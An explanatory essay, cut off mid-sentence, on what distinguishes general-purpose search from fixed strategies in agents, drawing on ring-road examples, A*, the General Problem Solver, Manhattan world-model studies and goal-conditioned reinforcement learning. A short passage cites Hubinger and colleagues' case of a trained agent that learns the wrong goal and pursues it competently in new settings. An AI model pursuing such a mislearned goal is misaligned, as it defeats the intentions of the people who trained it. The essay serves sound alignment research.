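# What counts as general-purpose search in an agent: planning toward arbitrary goals versus fixed strategies

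## Two ways to reach a goal

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a piece of software. Agents that reliably bring about some result do so in two broad ways. Some use what they know of the world to work out what to do when they act. Others carry out responses that evolution, training or a programmer has already set. General-purpose search is an example of the first. John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) describes it as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. Outside observers often cannot tell which way an agent works, and researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence have put much effort into tests that might distinguish the two.

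A dung beetle illustrates the second way. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence, describes how the beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle walks on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. When nothing interrupts the beetle, it seems to understand what the plug is for.

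### Three agents on a ring

Suppose five places, A to E, lie in order around a ring, with roads of equal length joining neighbours. Three agents travel the ring one road at a time.

Agent 1 has a card for getting to C. The card has four entries, each giving the next turn from one of the other places. Agent 2 has a table that gives the next turn for every pair of start and goal, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 entries. Agent 3 has only the list of five roads and works out a route whenever someone names a destination.

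Here is agent 2's full table. Each row is a current place, each column is a destination, and each cell gives the neighbouring place the agent should go to next.

| At | to A | to B | to C | to D | to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | **B** | **B** | E | E |
| B | **A** | – | C | C | **A** |
| C | **B** | B | – | D | D |
| D | E | C | C | – | E |
| E | A | **A** | D | D | – |

Agent 1's card is just the column for C. If its goal is changed to D, it still goes to C because it has no way to take in a new goal. Agents 2 and 3 can both handle the change. As long as the ring is intact, they behave identically, choosing the same next turn for all 20 combinations of location and goal.

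If the road between A and B closes, the six entries in bold become wrong: those at A for B and C, those at B for A and E, the one at C for A, and the one at E for B. The error at C doesn't show immediately because the road from C to B is still open. Agent 2 sets off for A and gets stuck only when it reaches B.

Agent 3 deletes one road from its list. When asked for a route from C to A, it finds that C has two neighbours, B and D. No road leads onward from B any more, but one leads from D to E and another from E to A. The agent therefore finds the route C, D, E, A without having been prepared for this case.

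Someone could repair agent 2's table, but they would have to find the six bad entries and work out what belongs in them, which is the work agent 3 does itself. Someone also had to find the routes in the original table before writing them down. Russell and Norvig point out that when an agent runs on stored rules, its designer has computed the right action in advance.

The difference in size grows quickly with the number of places. On a ring of 1,000 places, agent 2 needs 999,000 table entries and agent 3 needs 1,000 roads. Closing a single road makes about 250,000 of those entries wrong.

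### The words for the parts

A *goal* is the outcome an agent is supposed to bring about, such as being at C. A *plan* is a course of action meant to achieve a goal, such as "from C go to D, then E, then A".

A *policy* is any rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. All three agents have one, because the term doesn't specify how the agent carries out the rule. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a 2024 essay on the internal structure of planners, uses "policy" for this reason, to label something that may or may not be an agent in a stricter sense.

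A *fixed strategy* is a policy whose responses are stored before the agent has to act. Agents 1 and 2 both follow fixed strategies. A fixed strategy can be a short rule. For example, "Keep going clockwise until you arrive" reaches every goal on the intact ring, though it can take four roads, while the shortest route never takes more than two. The 2024 essay gives a similar example, in which a traveller gets through any loop-free maze by always following the left wall. Reaching many goals is therefore weak evidence of planning if the world is easy enough.

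A *world model* is information in an agent that predicts what follows from each action in each situation. Agent 3's list of roads is one, as it predicts where each turn will lead. Agent 2 is slightly harder to classify, because a reader could reconstruct all five roads from the entries for neighbouring places in its table. Agent 2 never does this, so the information doesn't help it when a road closes.

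*Search* means considering possible actions or routes and choosing one that leads to the goal. Agent 3 searches when it tries the route through B, finds it blocked and continues through D.

Russell and Norvig make much the same distinction using a taxi. A driver that follows stored rules for when to turn has rules that "only work for a single destination", while a driver that reasons from a goal needs only the new address. If it starts to rain, the goal-based driver updates its knowledge of how well the brakes work and adjusts everything it does that depends on braking, whereas the rule-based driver needs a large number of new rules. Agent 1 fails when given a new address, but agent 2 doesn't, because it has a column for every address. Only a change in the world, such as the rain or the closed road, distinguishes agent 2 from agent 3.

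### What a system does and how it does it

On the intact ring, agents 2 and 3 behave the same way but have different structures. *Behavior versus structure*, a short explainer on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), sets out the distinction mathematically. A function is a set of input-output pairs, so two procedures that produce the same pairs compute the same function, however they do it. For example, doubling a number and adding it to itself are different procedures for the same function. Sorting methods all return the same sorted list, but some take far longer than others. Russell and Norvig's example is the square root, which a machine can look up in a huge table or compute with a few lines of code.

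The speed and length of an agent's computation can hint at which procedure it uses, even when its answers don't. Agent 3 may need more time to find a distant place than a near one, while agent 2 reads one table cell in either case. This evidence is weak, because a fast searcher could easily finish before a slow table reader.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer by its internal structure. A system counts only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer because the search was done by the person who designed it. By that standard, agent 2 isn't an optimizer either, since it performs well by following a strategy that somebody else planned.

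To show that an agent belongs with agent 3, we have to change its goal or its world and observe what it does, or examine its internal workings. A record of the goals it has reached is not enough, at least while the world stays as it was when the agent acquired its responses.

### Who asks, and what turns on the answer

Psychologists who study habit in animals and people ask, for example, whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the outcome or because seeing the lever has come to trigger the press.

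In agent foundations it takes the form of a conjecture. *Agent structure problem*, a 2024 essay from the research group Dovetail, says roughly that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. It proposes three parts for that structure: a world model, a planning module and a representation of what the agent values. Agent 2 is a kind of exception, and anyone trying to prove the conjecture has to find a way to rule out giant tables.

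Researchers who inspect trained neural networks also ask this question. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, look inside language models for representations of a goal that precede an action and guide it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, study a language model navigating a grid and argue that behavioural tests should be supplemented by examining the model's internal representations. An agent can fail a behavioural test because it lacks skill, even if it is pursuing the goal, and it can pass while pursuing something else.

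Whether an agent searches or follows a fixed strategy mainly affects how it will act in situations where nobody has watched it. If we know that agent 2 holds a table, we can predict that it will walk into the closed road. If we know that agent 3 searches a map, we can predict a detour that nobody has ever seen it take. Prediction is harder in a case described by Hubinger and colleagues, where training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes and every door happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, or it may go just as competently to the red objects, because both goals would have earned the same reward in training. If it has learned the wrong goal, planning well will make it good at reaching that goal, whereas the dung beetle's mistakes stay small.

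Dovetail describes how the conjecture matters for safety. If it is mostly true, outsiders could estimate from a system's behaviour alone how much of a planner it must be. If it is false, some systems perform reliably in many environments without being planners, and Dovetail would consider those less dangerous.

### A network that learned Manhattan

Manhattan, a real counterpart of the ring, shows how far behaviour can mislead. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented it as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A table like agent 2's would need about 21 million entries to cover this map. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the next turn in a route from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. For pairs of places that were not in its training data, a network trained on shortest routes produced the true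 shortest route 97% of the time, much as agent 3 would.

The researchers then replaced the network's choice with a random legal one, with a probability of 1% at each turn. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. These "detours" are forced turns and don't close any streets, so a complete table would still have had a correct entry for wherever the traveller ended up. On this test the network did worse than agent 2.

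A second network, trained on random walks, performed much better and still completed 74% of its routes validly when three in four turns were random. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from its outputs, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that their networks were very far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the wandering network contains an accurate map of the streets. From its internal activity, they could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested. They also showed that the network uses this information to choose turns. When they altered the activity to represent a different intersection, one road from the destination, the network chose the correct turn for the new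 position in 93% of trials, against 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The network makes illegal turns because it loses track of its position. Its internal codes for thousands of intersections overlap, and late in a long ride, when the goal is still far away, the signal for the current position becomes so weak that the signal for another can overwhelm it. Strengthening the signal for the current position raised the share of rides that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%.

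In a network that learned from shortest routes, the same measurement succeeded for only 12.7% of intersections, so the training that produced the most planner-like routes also produced a much poorer map. Vafa and colleagues' tests ranked the networks in the right order, but the researchers misread the wandering network's errors as evidence of a bad map. The map was good, but the network sometimes failed to track its position on it. This is also evidence that the right structure doesn't guarantee the right behaviour in new conditions.

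A good map doesn't make the wandering network an agent 3 either. Beckmann and colleagues describe two mechanisms it uses to pick a turn. One favours turns that are legal at the current intersection, and the other, which they call a goal compass, favours turns that point toward the destination. When they removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places. The network could use both mechanisms at each intersection without ever working out a route.

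## What general-purpose search is

John Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves the goal or at least scores well on it. Planning a route to any named destination is a simple case. The network that learned Manhattan from random walks had a good map and a sense of direction, but it may never have planned a route.

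His example is a man called Benito, whose work over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas and setting the moderation policy of a website. Benito did most of these things only once and still did a decent job, so practice at each task can't explain how well he did.

Wentworth's definition covers only the planning part of such a job. It leaves out gathering information, building and updating a model of the world, carrying out the plan, and noticing when the plan needs to change. To house 13 people, somebody has to find out which rooms are free, decide who goes where, and phone the landlords. Search handles only the second step, turning a list of rooms and a list of guests into an arrangement. If the list of rooms is out of date, a search that makes no mistakes can still put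 a guest in an occupied room.

The definition also doesn't specify how the process works internally. It uses consequences only to check the resulting plan, by working out what the plan would bring about and comparing that with the goal. The process also doesn't have to solve every possible problem, since no practical method could.

In a comment on the essay, Alex Turner asked why Wentworth didn't call this "general-purpose planning", since "search" brings particular algorithms to mind. Wentworth replied that he wanted readers to think of those algorithms. He thinks they are less like trial and error, and more like human thinking, than most people suppose.

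### Two other definitions

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher whom Wentworth was answering, described search as "enumerating possible actions and evaluating their consequences". In his view, a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before it answers, so a program that tries thousands of chess moves is near one end of the scale and a thermostat is at the other. A person who solves a hard problem by weighing a few dozen ideas is not very search-like on this scale, but Wentworth treats that person as the main example of search. Their disagreement is partly about the word "search", but the definition affects what an investigator looks for inside a system. An investigator using Vendrov's definition would look for a long list of candidate actions, while one using Wentworth's would look for something that produces plans when the goal is new.

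Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which ruled out the bottle cap, requires a system both to search and to represent its objective explicitly. Without the requirement of explicit representation, everything would have an objective. For example, a bottle cap perfectly maximises the score "1 if it behaves as it does, 0 otherwise", but we learn nothing about bottle caps from this.

This definition requires more of a system's internals than Wentworth's but is wider in other ways. One fixed objective is enough, so a chess program that can only try to win at chess is an optimizer, though its search is not general-purpose. The options don't have to be plans, so a learning algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors also counts. Hubinger and colleagues concede that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to say whether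 a given network is one.

Wentworth's description of search by its input and output needs some condition of this kind, because a table of complete routes for the ring of five places would also take in a goal and return a plan. The way to exclude the table is to define search by how the system arrives at the plan.

### The General Problem Solver

The idea long predates the recent arguments about it. In *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, Newell and Simon (1958) presented what became known as the General Problem Solver, a program intended to work on many kinds of problem. They took many of its basic mechanisms from records of people thinking aloud as they worked on problems.

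Its central method is *means-ends analysis*. The program starts with descriptions of the present situation and the goal, a list of actions with the conditions for using each one, and a table that links kinds of difference to actions that reduce them. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick out a difference. If there is none, stop.
2. Find an action that reduces this kind of difference.
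3. If the conditions for the action hold, apply it and go back to step 1.
4. If they don't hold, make those conditions a new goal, run the whole procedure on that goal, and then return to the action.

When an action leads nowhere, the program can go back and try another.

Suppose someone at home in London wants to be in Edinburgh. The difference is several hundred kilometres, and the table links long distances to trains. Taking a train requires being at the station, which is three kilometres away, so getting there becomes the new goal. The table links three kilometres to buses. Taking a bus requires being at the stop, which is 200 metres away, and the table links 200 metres to walking. Walking has no unmet conditions. The finished plan is to walk, take the bus and then take the train, which is the reverse of the order in which the procedure found the steps.

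The loop that planned the trip to Edinburgh can also solve 5x + 2 = 3x + 10, where the goal is an expression of the form "x = a number". The first difference from the goal is the 3x on the right, and subtracting it from both sides gives 2x + 2 = 10. The next is the 2 on the left, and subtracting it gives 2x = 8. The last is the multiplier, and dividing by it gives x = 4. In this case the loop never tries a number to see whether it fits and never has to backtrack, so it would hardly count as search if search meant generating many candidates.

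The program uses the same loop for every problem, and people supply the facts about trains or algebra separately. This separation makes the program general, but only over problems that people have already put into the right form. Someone has to describe the situation, list the actions and fill in the table of differences before the program can start.

### Avoiding a list of whole plans

Wentworth uses a trip to the grocery store to show how people plan without producing complete plans, discarding the bad ones and repeating. He calls that method "babble and prune", and many people picture search this way. A busy person looks at the calendar first, because few hours are free. The choice of store can wait, because there are a dozen and one is bound to be near wherever the person is. The shopper then realises that frozen food has to go straight home, which favours an hour at the end of the day.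 The exact route and the space in the car's boot hardly affect the plan.

Suppose there are 50 possible hours in the week, 12 stores and 4 routes to each store. That makes 50 × 12 × 4 = 2,400 complete plans, but someone who settles the hour first, then the store and then the route checks only 50 + 12 + 4 = 66 options. The hour chosen first may rule out the best store, but that risk is worth taking for a person with little time and many stores to choose from. If the whole week is free and there is only one store, far away, it makes more sense to start with the store's opening hours.

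Leon Lang, another commenter on Wentworth's essay, objected that a computer asked to find open stores still has to go through a list of all stores. Wentworth agreed but replied that going through a list is harmless once the problem is small. The important part is how the large problem was broken into small ones.

*Searching for Search*, an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, measures this narrowing in bits of optimization. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so a process that starts with 2^N candidates and ends with one has done N bits of optimization. Going from 2,400 shopping plans to one takes about 11.2 bits. Choosing the hour accounts for 5.6 of them, the store for 3.6 and the route for 2. The shopper has done as much narrowing as someone who compared all 2,400 plans, but nearly all of it came from decisions about parts of a plan.

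Splitting a problem into subproblems can save far more work. Suppose a road trip passes through 31 towns in a fixed order, with two roads between each town and the next. There are 2^30 possible routes, a little over a billion. But a traveller looking for the shortest one only has to look at 60 roads, picking the shorter of each pair, because each choice has no effect on the others. Real problems rarely divide into such independent parts, but route-finding algorithms still benefit from solving subproblems. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, they find routes from Los Angeles to places on the way, such as Sacramento and Portland, and build on those.

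Getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento is also a route problem, so the procedure can call itself with Sacramento as the destination instead of Seattle. Computer scientists call this *recursion*, and it works only if the procedure accepts the destination as an input. Even a system whose only final goal is Seattle benefits from a retargetable search, because the places in between serve as temporary goals. Wentworth also expects training to favour retargetable search for this reason, but that claim is separate and more contested.

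Chess players narrow their options in a similar way. A player who sees a threat can ignore every plan that doesn't deal with it. Experienced players also see familiar groups of pieces as single units, which leaves them less to think about. Masters remember positions from real games much better than novices do, but this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. *Searching for Search* uses such cases to warn that a neural network may search over threats or patterns instead of moves, and that an investigator who looks only for complete plans could miss them.

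### A route search worked through

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced A* (pronounced "A star"), which is still a standard method for finding routes. It uses a *heuristic*, a cheap estimate that tells the search where to look first. For each place n that it has reached, A* adds two numbers:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance from n to the goal. A* picks the place with the lowest total. If that place is the goal, A* stops. Otherwise A* *expands* the place, which means following every road out of it and calculating totals for the places those roads lead to, and then picks again.

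Suppose a traveller starts at S, where one 2 km road leads to X and another leads to Y. By road, X is 6 km from G and 2 km from H, while Y is 3 km from G and 6 km from H. The estimate h is the straight-line distance to the goal.

| Goal | Place | Road so far (g) | Straight line to goal (h) | Total (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | X | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| G | Y | 2 | 3 | **5** |
| H | X | 2 | 2 | **4** |
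| H | Y | 2 | 5 | 7 |

When the goal is G, A* expands S and gets totals of 7 for X and 5 for Y. It expands Y and reaches G after 2 + 3 = 5 km. The remaining distance at G is 0, so its total is 5, the lowest on the list, and A* stops. It never expands X, so it never evaluates the 6 km road from X to G.

A* can safely ignore X here. No road from X to G can be shorter than the straight line, so every route through X is at least 7 km long, and A* has already found one of 5 km. Hart and colleagues proved in general that A* finds a shortest route if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance. If an estimate is too high, A* can miss the shortest route. For example, if the traveller believed that Y was 9 km from G, Y's total would be 11. A* would then expand X first, find the 8 km route and stop before finding the 5 km one.

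An estimate of zero everywhere is also safe, but it gives no guidance. A* would then expand X, Y and even H before choosing the route to G, because all three are less than 5 km from the start. With straight-line distances, it expands only Y after S.

Now the traveller wants to go to H. The roads and the procedure stay the same, but the straight-line distances are now measured to H. The total is 4 for X and 7 for Y, so A* goes through X and arrives after 4 km. Nobody has to give it a rule such as "for H, turn towards X". To change the goal in a trained network, by contrast, someone would first have to find where the network holds it.

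### Where heuristics come from

A heuristic seems to bring specialised knowledge back into a general method. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with planning a road trip but is useless for moderating an online debate. If somebody had to invent a new heuristic for every task, there would be little point in calling the search general-purpose.

Judea Pearl (1983), in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics*, argued that people find heuristics by solving a simplified version of the problem. One way to simplify a problem is to delete some of its constraints, which makes a *relaxed* problem. On the road map, the constraint to delete is that the traveller must stay on the roads. Without it, the traveller can go straight to the goal, so the straight-line distance is the exact answer to the relaxed problem. The traveller can still take any road route, so the best relaxed route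 can't be longer than the best road route. The estimate is therefore never too high, and A* keeps its guarantee.

Another of Pearl's examples is the 8-puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three board. The player slides tiles into the one empty square until they are in the right order. If tiles could climb over each other, each could go directly to its proper square, and the number of moves would be the sum of the tiles' distances from those squares. In one position that Pearl describes, the player has three possible moves, which leave sums of 2, 4 and 4. The move that leaves 2 is the right one, and two more slides finish the puzzle. A cruder heuristic counts the tiles that are out of place, as if a tile could jump anywhere in one move. Its estimates are never higher than the sum of distances and are often lower, so it rules out fewer positions.

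Wentworth describes relaxation as a general method for producing heuristics. The agent ignores most of the constraints, solves the simpler problem, and uses that solution to guide work on the full problem. The shopper does this by looking for a free hour before considering anything else. Here the relaxed problem gives the shopper the beginning of a plan instead of a number, and the shopper then adds the other constraints back.

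Someone or something must choose which constraints to drop. Pearl's example of a bad choice is letting tiles in the 8-puzzle also jump diagonally. This loosens the rules, but it gives a search more moves to examine at every step, and the puzzle might be no easier to solve. He outlined a mechanical procedure that keeps removing constraints until the problem splits into nearly independent parts. *Machine Discovery of Effective Admissible Heuristics* describes a later program, Absolver II, that was built to discover heuristics by transforming problems, and notes that people can take years to find good ones. So there are general methods for producing heuristics, but they still need a suitable description of the problem.

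Heuristics also carry over from one goal to another. On the road map, the estimates for G and H use the same geometry and differ only in where the line ends. Wentworth attributes this to problems in the same environment sharing many constraints. For example, a person with little free time benefits from choosing a time first when planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. *Searching for Search* makes the same point with long journeys, nearly all of which involve booking a flight and getting to an airport, whatever the destination.

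A change in the environment can do more damage. If a flood carries away all the bridges over a river, places on the far bank are still close in a straight line. The straight-line estimate remains safe because it is still too low, but it now leads the search to the wrong stretch of river for every destination on the other side. Even without a flood, the heuristic is no use for some goals, such as finding the cheapest ticket instead of the shortest road. Wentworth claims that heuristics are *relatively* independent of the goal, and this holds best among goals of a similar kind.

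### Hard cases

Oliver Sourbut, also commenting on Wentworth's essay, thought the definition slightly too broad because it seems to include solving a least-squares problem by matrix inversion. Least squares is a way of fitting a line to data. Suppose the measurements are 2 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2, and the task is to find the line y = bx that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. A formula gives the answer at once:

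b = (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) / (1² + 2²) = 8/5 = 1.6

The squared errors then add up to 0.20. Slopes of 1.5 and 1.7 would both give 0.25, but the formula finds the best slope without testing them. With several unknowns, the division becomes inverting a matrix (a grid of numbers), and the calculation still finds the best answer without trying others.

Sourbut calls matrix inversion a powerful heuristic and reserves "search" for processes that weigh proposals. A person with data to fit might recognize the type of problem, remember matrix inversion, judge that it will work, and then carry it out. Judging whether inversion will work counts as weighing a proposal, because the person could have rejected it and looked for another method if there were too many unknowns for it to be practical. On this view, the matrix calculation is one step in a search that the person conducts, which seems a better description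 than calling the arithmetic itself a search.

It also settles the case of an expert who considers a single plan and accepts it. Vendrov's count would give this expert a very low score. For Sourbut, one proposal can be enough if the expert assesses it and would have rejected a bad one. For example, two drivers might always think first of the route under a low bridge. In an ordinary car they both take it, but one checks the vehicle's height each time and the other acts out of habit. In a tall van, the first driver would change route and the second would hit the bridge.

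An image classifier is a network that labels a picture by narrowing many possible labels to one. Choosing one label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. The network scores each label and returns the highest, which slightly resembles weighing proposals, but the scores don't predict what would happen if the network chose a given label, and the network receives no goal along with the picture. Hubinger and colleagues say that, in general, such networks are produced by optimization but don't perform it. *Searching for Search* uses the classifier to warn that a definition based only on narrowing will include processes that few people have in mind when they worry about search inside a network. Counting bits measures how much a process narrows the options, but doesn't show where the bits came from. In the classifier, they come from what training stored in the network.

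Natural selection produces variants, tests them against the world and keeps those that reproduce. *Searching for Search* lists it among the processes that clearly resemble search but that not everyone would accept as search. Natural selection fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition poorly because nature has no explicit measure of fitness, and they offer their own comparison between evolution and machine learning only as an analogy.

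Natural selection also doesn't take a goal as input. A sheep breeder can supply one by keeping the animals with the most wool one decade and the fastest-growing ones the next. The breeder and flock together can therefore take different goals, though they produce sheep rather than plans. Without a breeder, natural selection is search in a loose sense, but it isn't general-purpose search.

### How broad is a broad range?

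Wentworth doesn't say how many goals make a range broad, and counting them wouldn't help much. For example, a barge on open water could have two thrusters that can also run in reverse. For every second it runs, the first moves the barge a metre east, and the second moves it a metre east and a metre north. The barge can reach a point x metres east and y metres north by running the second thruster for y seconds and the first for x − y seconds. This rule gives a correct plan for any of infinitely many destinations with one subtraction, but it can fail if there is a single rock in the way.

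A method's generality is better measured by how much the goals and circumstances can differ before someone has to supply a new method than by the number of goals it can handle. Counting goals would make the barge's rule far more general than A*, which has only a handful of destinations on the map of S, X, Y, G and H. Yet A* would also cope with a blocked road or an entirely different map. Sourbut's matrix calculation is narrow by this measure because it accepts endless sets of data but solves only one kind of problem.

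Generality in this sense comes in degrees. The General Problem Solver is more general than A* on a road map, since it can also do algebra, and Benito is more general than either. Systems also differ in how much of the work they do after the goal arrives. Wentworth points out that a search can store the answers to recurring subproblems, which he regards as a way of speeding up search and not as a heuristic. Lucius Bushnaq disagreed in the comments, arguing that relaxing a problem and remembering an old answer both replace a hard problem with a related easy one. Either way, a system has less left to search for as it stores more answers.

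General-purpose search can be a real property even though it comes in degrees, as height does. But the claim that a system has it is too vague to test unless it specifies the goals, the environment and the amount of computation allowed. For example, one could test whether a system can find, within a second, the shortest route between any two towns on any road map of up to 10,000 towns. A system could pass that test and still be unable to find the cheapest train ticket.

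## How many goals, and where the goal is held

Agents 2 and 3 on the ring can both head for any of the five places, but only agent 3 searches for its route. Serving many goals and searching are separate properties, and an agent can have either without the other.

| | One goal | Many goals |
|---|---|---|
| **No search** | Agent 1's card for getting to C | Agent 2's table, or a trained network that reacts to whatever goal it receives |
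| **Search** | A chess engine built to win | Agent 3, or A* on a road map |

General-purpose search can occur only in the bottom right cell, and only if the range of goals is broad. The chess engine searches, but it can't be given any goal except winning. The network in the top right cell is the easiest to mistake for a planner, because it takes a goal as input and reaches it, sometimes in places it never visited in training.

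### How a policy learns many goals

A *goal-conditioned policy* takes a goal as input along with its observation. The term covers networks that plan internally and networks that don't. Researchers often train these policies by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The trainer sets a goal for each attempt and rewards the agent for reaching it.

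An agent early in training fails most attempts and so gets almost no reward. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) introduced a common remedy, which is to also train the agent as if its goal had been whatever it actually reached. The paper explains this with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

Suppose a beginner on the ring starts at A with the goal E, and wanders to B, C and D before time runs out. The trip fails to reach E, but it contains successful trips from A to B, C and D, from B to C and D, and from C to D. These give six entries for a table like agent 2's, and five of them are right. The wrong one is "at A, to reach D, go to B", which takes three roads, while going through E takes two.

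The simplest way to use such data is to copy the recorded move for each new goal, an approach that *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes. On the ring, it would copy the bad entry along with the good ones. Other methods learn a value for each move. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained networks to estimate values from the situation and the goal together. A simple rule for the ring would be:

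Q(s, a, g) = 1 if move a from place s arrives at goal g; otherwise 0.9 × the highest Q at the next place, for the same goal

When the goal is D, going from E to D scores 1, so going from A to E scores 0.9. Going from A to B scores only 0.81, because B is still two roads from D. The agent can learn to prefer E from separate trips between A and E and between E and D, without having travelled the whole route.

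The step that looks like planning, joining two trips into a new route, happens during training. When the trained agent is at A with the goal D, it compares two stored numbers and takes the move with the larger one.

In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 512 goals in Craftax, a game resembling a two-dimensional Minecraft, which generates a new world for every attempt. The goals ranged from standing next to a tree to crafting a diamond pickaxe. Their network takes the current situation as input and outputs values for all 512 goals at once, and the agent then uses the values for the goal it is pursuing. The network can't be planning for that goal in particular, because it never receives it. Even so, it did well on hard goals compared with networks that take the goal as an input. It sometimes did worse on easy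 ones, which Matthews and colleagues attribute to the network having to divide its capacity among all the goals.

### Adding search to the same policy

*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2025) adds a planner to goal-conditioned policies that can already accept any location in a maze as a goal, without training the policies further. The planner samples situations from the training recordings and links them into a map. The length of each link is the number of steps between two situations, estimated from the policy's own values. These estimates are good over short distances but can place a shortcut through a wall over longer ones, so the planner penalises long links heavily. It then finds the shortest path to the goal and gives the policy nearby points on that path as temporary goals.

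In the largest mazes, one policy trained only on recordings of short trips reached 0.0% of its goals without the planner when it moved a simple point, 1.4% with a simulated four-legged "ant" and 4.4% with a simulated humanoid. With the planner, it reached 80.9%, 78.6% and 78.1%. The policy accepted the same goals in both conditions, so its ability to take a goal as input was very weak evidence that it could work out how to get there.

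The planner barely changed the ant's success rate when the recordings included long trips across the maze. The policy reached 65.0% of its goals alone and 65.8% with the planner. Someone who tested only these two agents could not have told from their success rates which one was searching.

### Changing only the goal

An agent is *retargetable* if it can serve a new goal when only the goal input changes. This suggests testing an agent by changing only that input and checking which parts of the agent help achieve the new goal.

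Mark Xu, commenting on Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), applied this test to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. He imagined asking it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this goal is met in every game, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. The example works if the goal is instead to have as many pawns as possible after move 40.

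Stockfish's search loop would still run, generating legal moves, examining the replies and comparing the resulting positions. But it can't look ahead to move 40 from the opening. If each position allows about 30 moves, there are 810,000 possible sequences over four turns and about 590 trillion over ten. Even with methods that skip most of these, the engine has to stop early and estimate how good each position is.

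Those estimates are about winning. Suppose one of the engine's pawns is one step from the far side of the board, where it would become a queen. The old evaluation rates that promotion as a large gain, but under the new goal it is the loss of a pawn. An engine that kept its old evaluation would go on making queens until its search reached move 40. Its endgame tables, which list the outcome of perfect play when only a few pieces remain, would be useless too, because they record who wins and not who keeps their pawns. Even the loop would need some care, because it assumes that the opponent is trying to lower the engine's score, and a real opponent might still be trying to win.

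So Stockfish's goal is in several places, and changing the way it scores a finished game changes only one of them. A programmer could quickly replace the evaluation with a count of pawns, and the engine would then avoid losing pawns in the next few moves. But a pawn count wouldn't show which positions keep pawns safe for another 20 moves. Xu expects that finding equally good heuristics would take a separate learning process. By contrast, A* needed no new heuristic when the traveller's goal changed from G to H.

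### Harder changes of goal

Retargetability, like generality, comes in degrees, and some changes of goal reveal more than others.

The smallest change is to give the agent a goal of a familiar kind that was missing from training. Agent 2 can't go to D if its table has no column for D, while agent 3 only needs D to be on its map. But a network can sometimes pass this test without searching, by treating a new goal like similar ones it has learned. Schaul and colleagues found that their networks could generalise to unseen goals.

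Some networks can also reach goals further away than any in training. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on nearby goals and tested them on distant ones. Their best method builds in the rule that the estimated distance from one place to another can't exceed the distance by way of a third. In a simple navigation task, it kept roughly 80% of its success rate when the distance doubled. They also measured whether waypoints along the route helped. If they don't, the policy may already have the benefits of planning without an explicit planner, or it may just be bad. A policy that moved at random got a perfect score on this measure, because waypoints made no difference to it.

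Combined goals are more demanding. Suppose an agent at B has to reach D without passing through C. Agent 2's table sends it straight to C, but agent 3 can cross C off its map and find the route B, A, E, D. A goal such as "go to B and then to D" is less revealing, because agent 2 can manage it if a person does the planning and gives it the two destinations one after the other.

The hardest change to handle is a different kind of goal, such as making the longest possible trip that visits no place twice. Agent 3's list of roads contains everything needed to find that trip, but the agent fails because it accepts only destinations as goals. A planner that accepts any way of scoring a trip could succeed. Matthews and colleagues' network can't take even an ordinary 513th goal until someone adds and trains an output for it.

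A fair grade also depends on how well the agent does after its goal is changed. One could compare it with an agent built for the new goal and given the same time to think. Stockfish, evaluating positions by pawn count, would keep more pawns than a player who moved at random, but it would probably lose badly to an engine developed for keeping pawns. Anyone reporting such a result should also say what the change required, which might be a new destination, a new heuristic or weeks of retraining.

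### "Just Retarget the Search"

If a trained AI system kept its goal in one place, people might be able to change what it pursues by rewriting that place. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* as a way to align AI systems, meaning to make them pursue what people intend. He called the strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It relies on good *interpretability* tools, which are methods for working out what happens inside a network, and on two assumptions:

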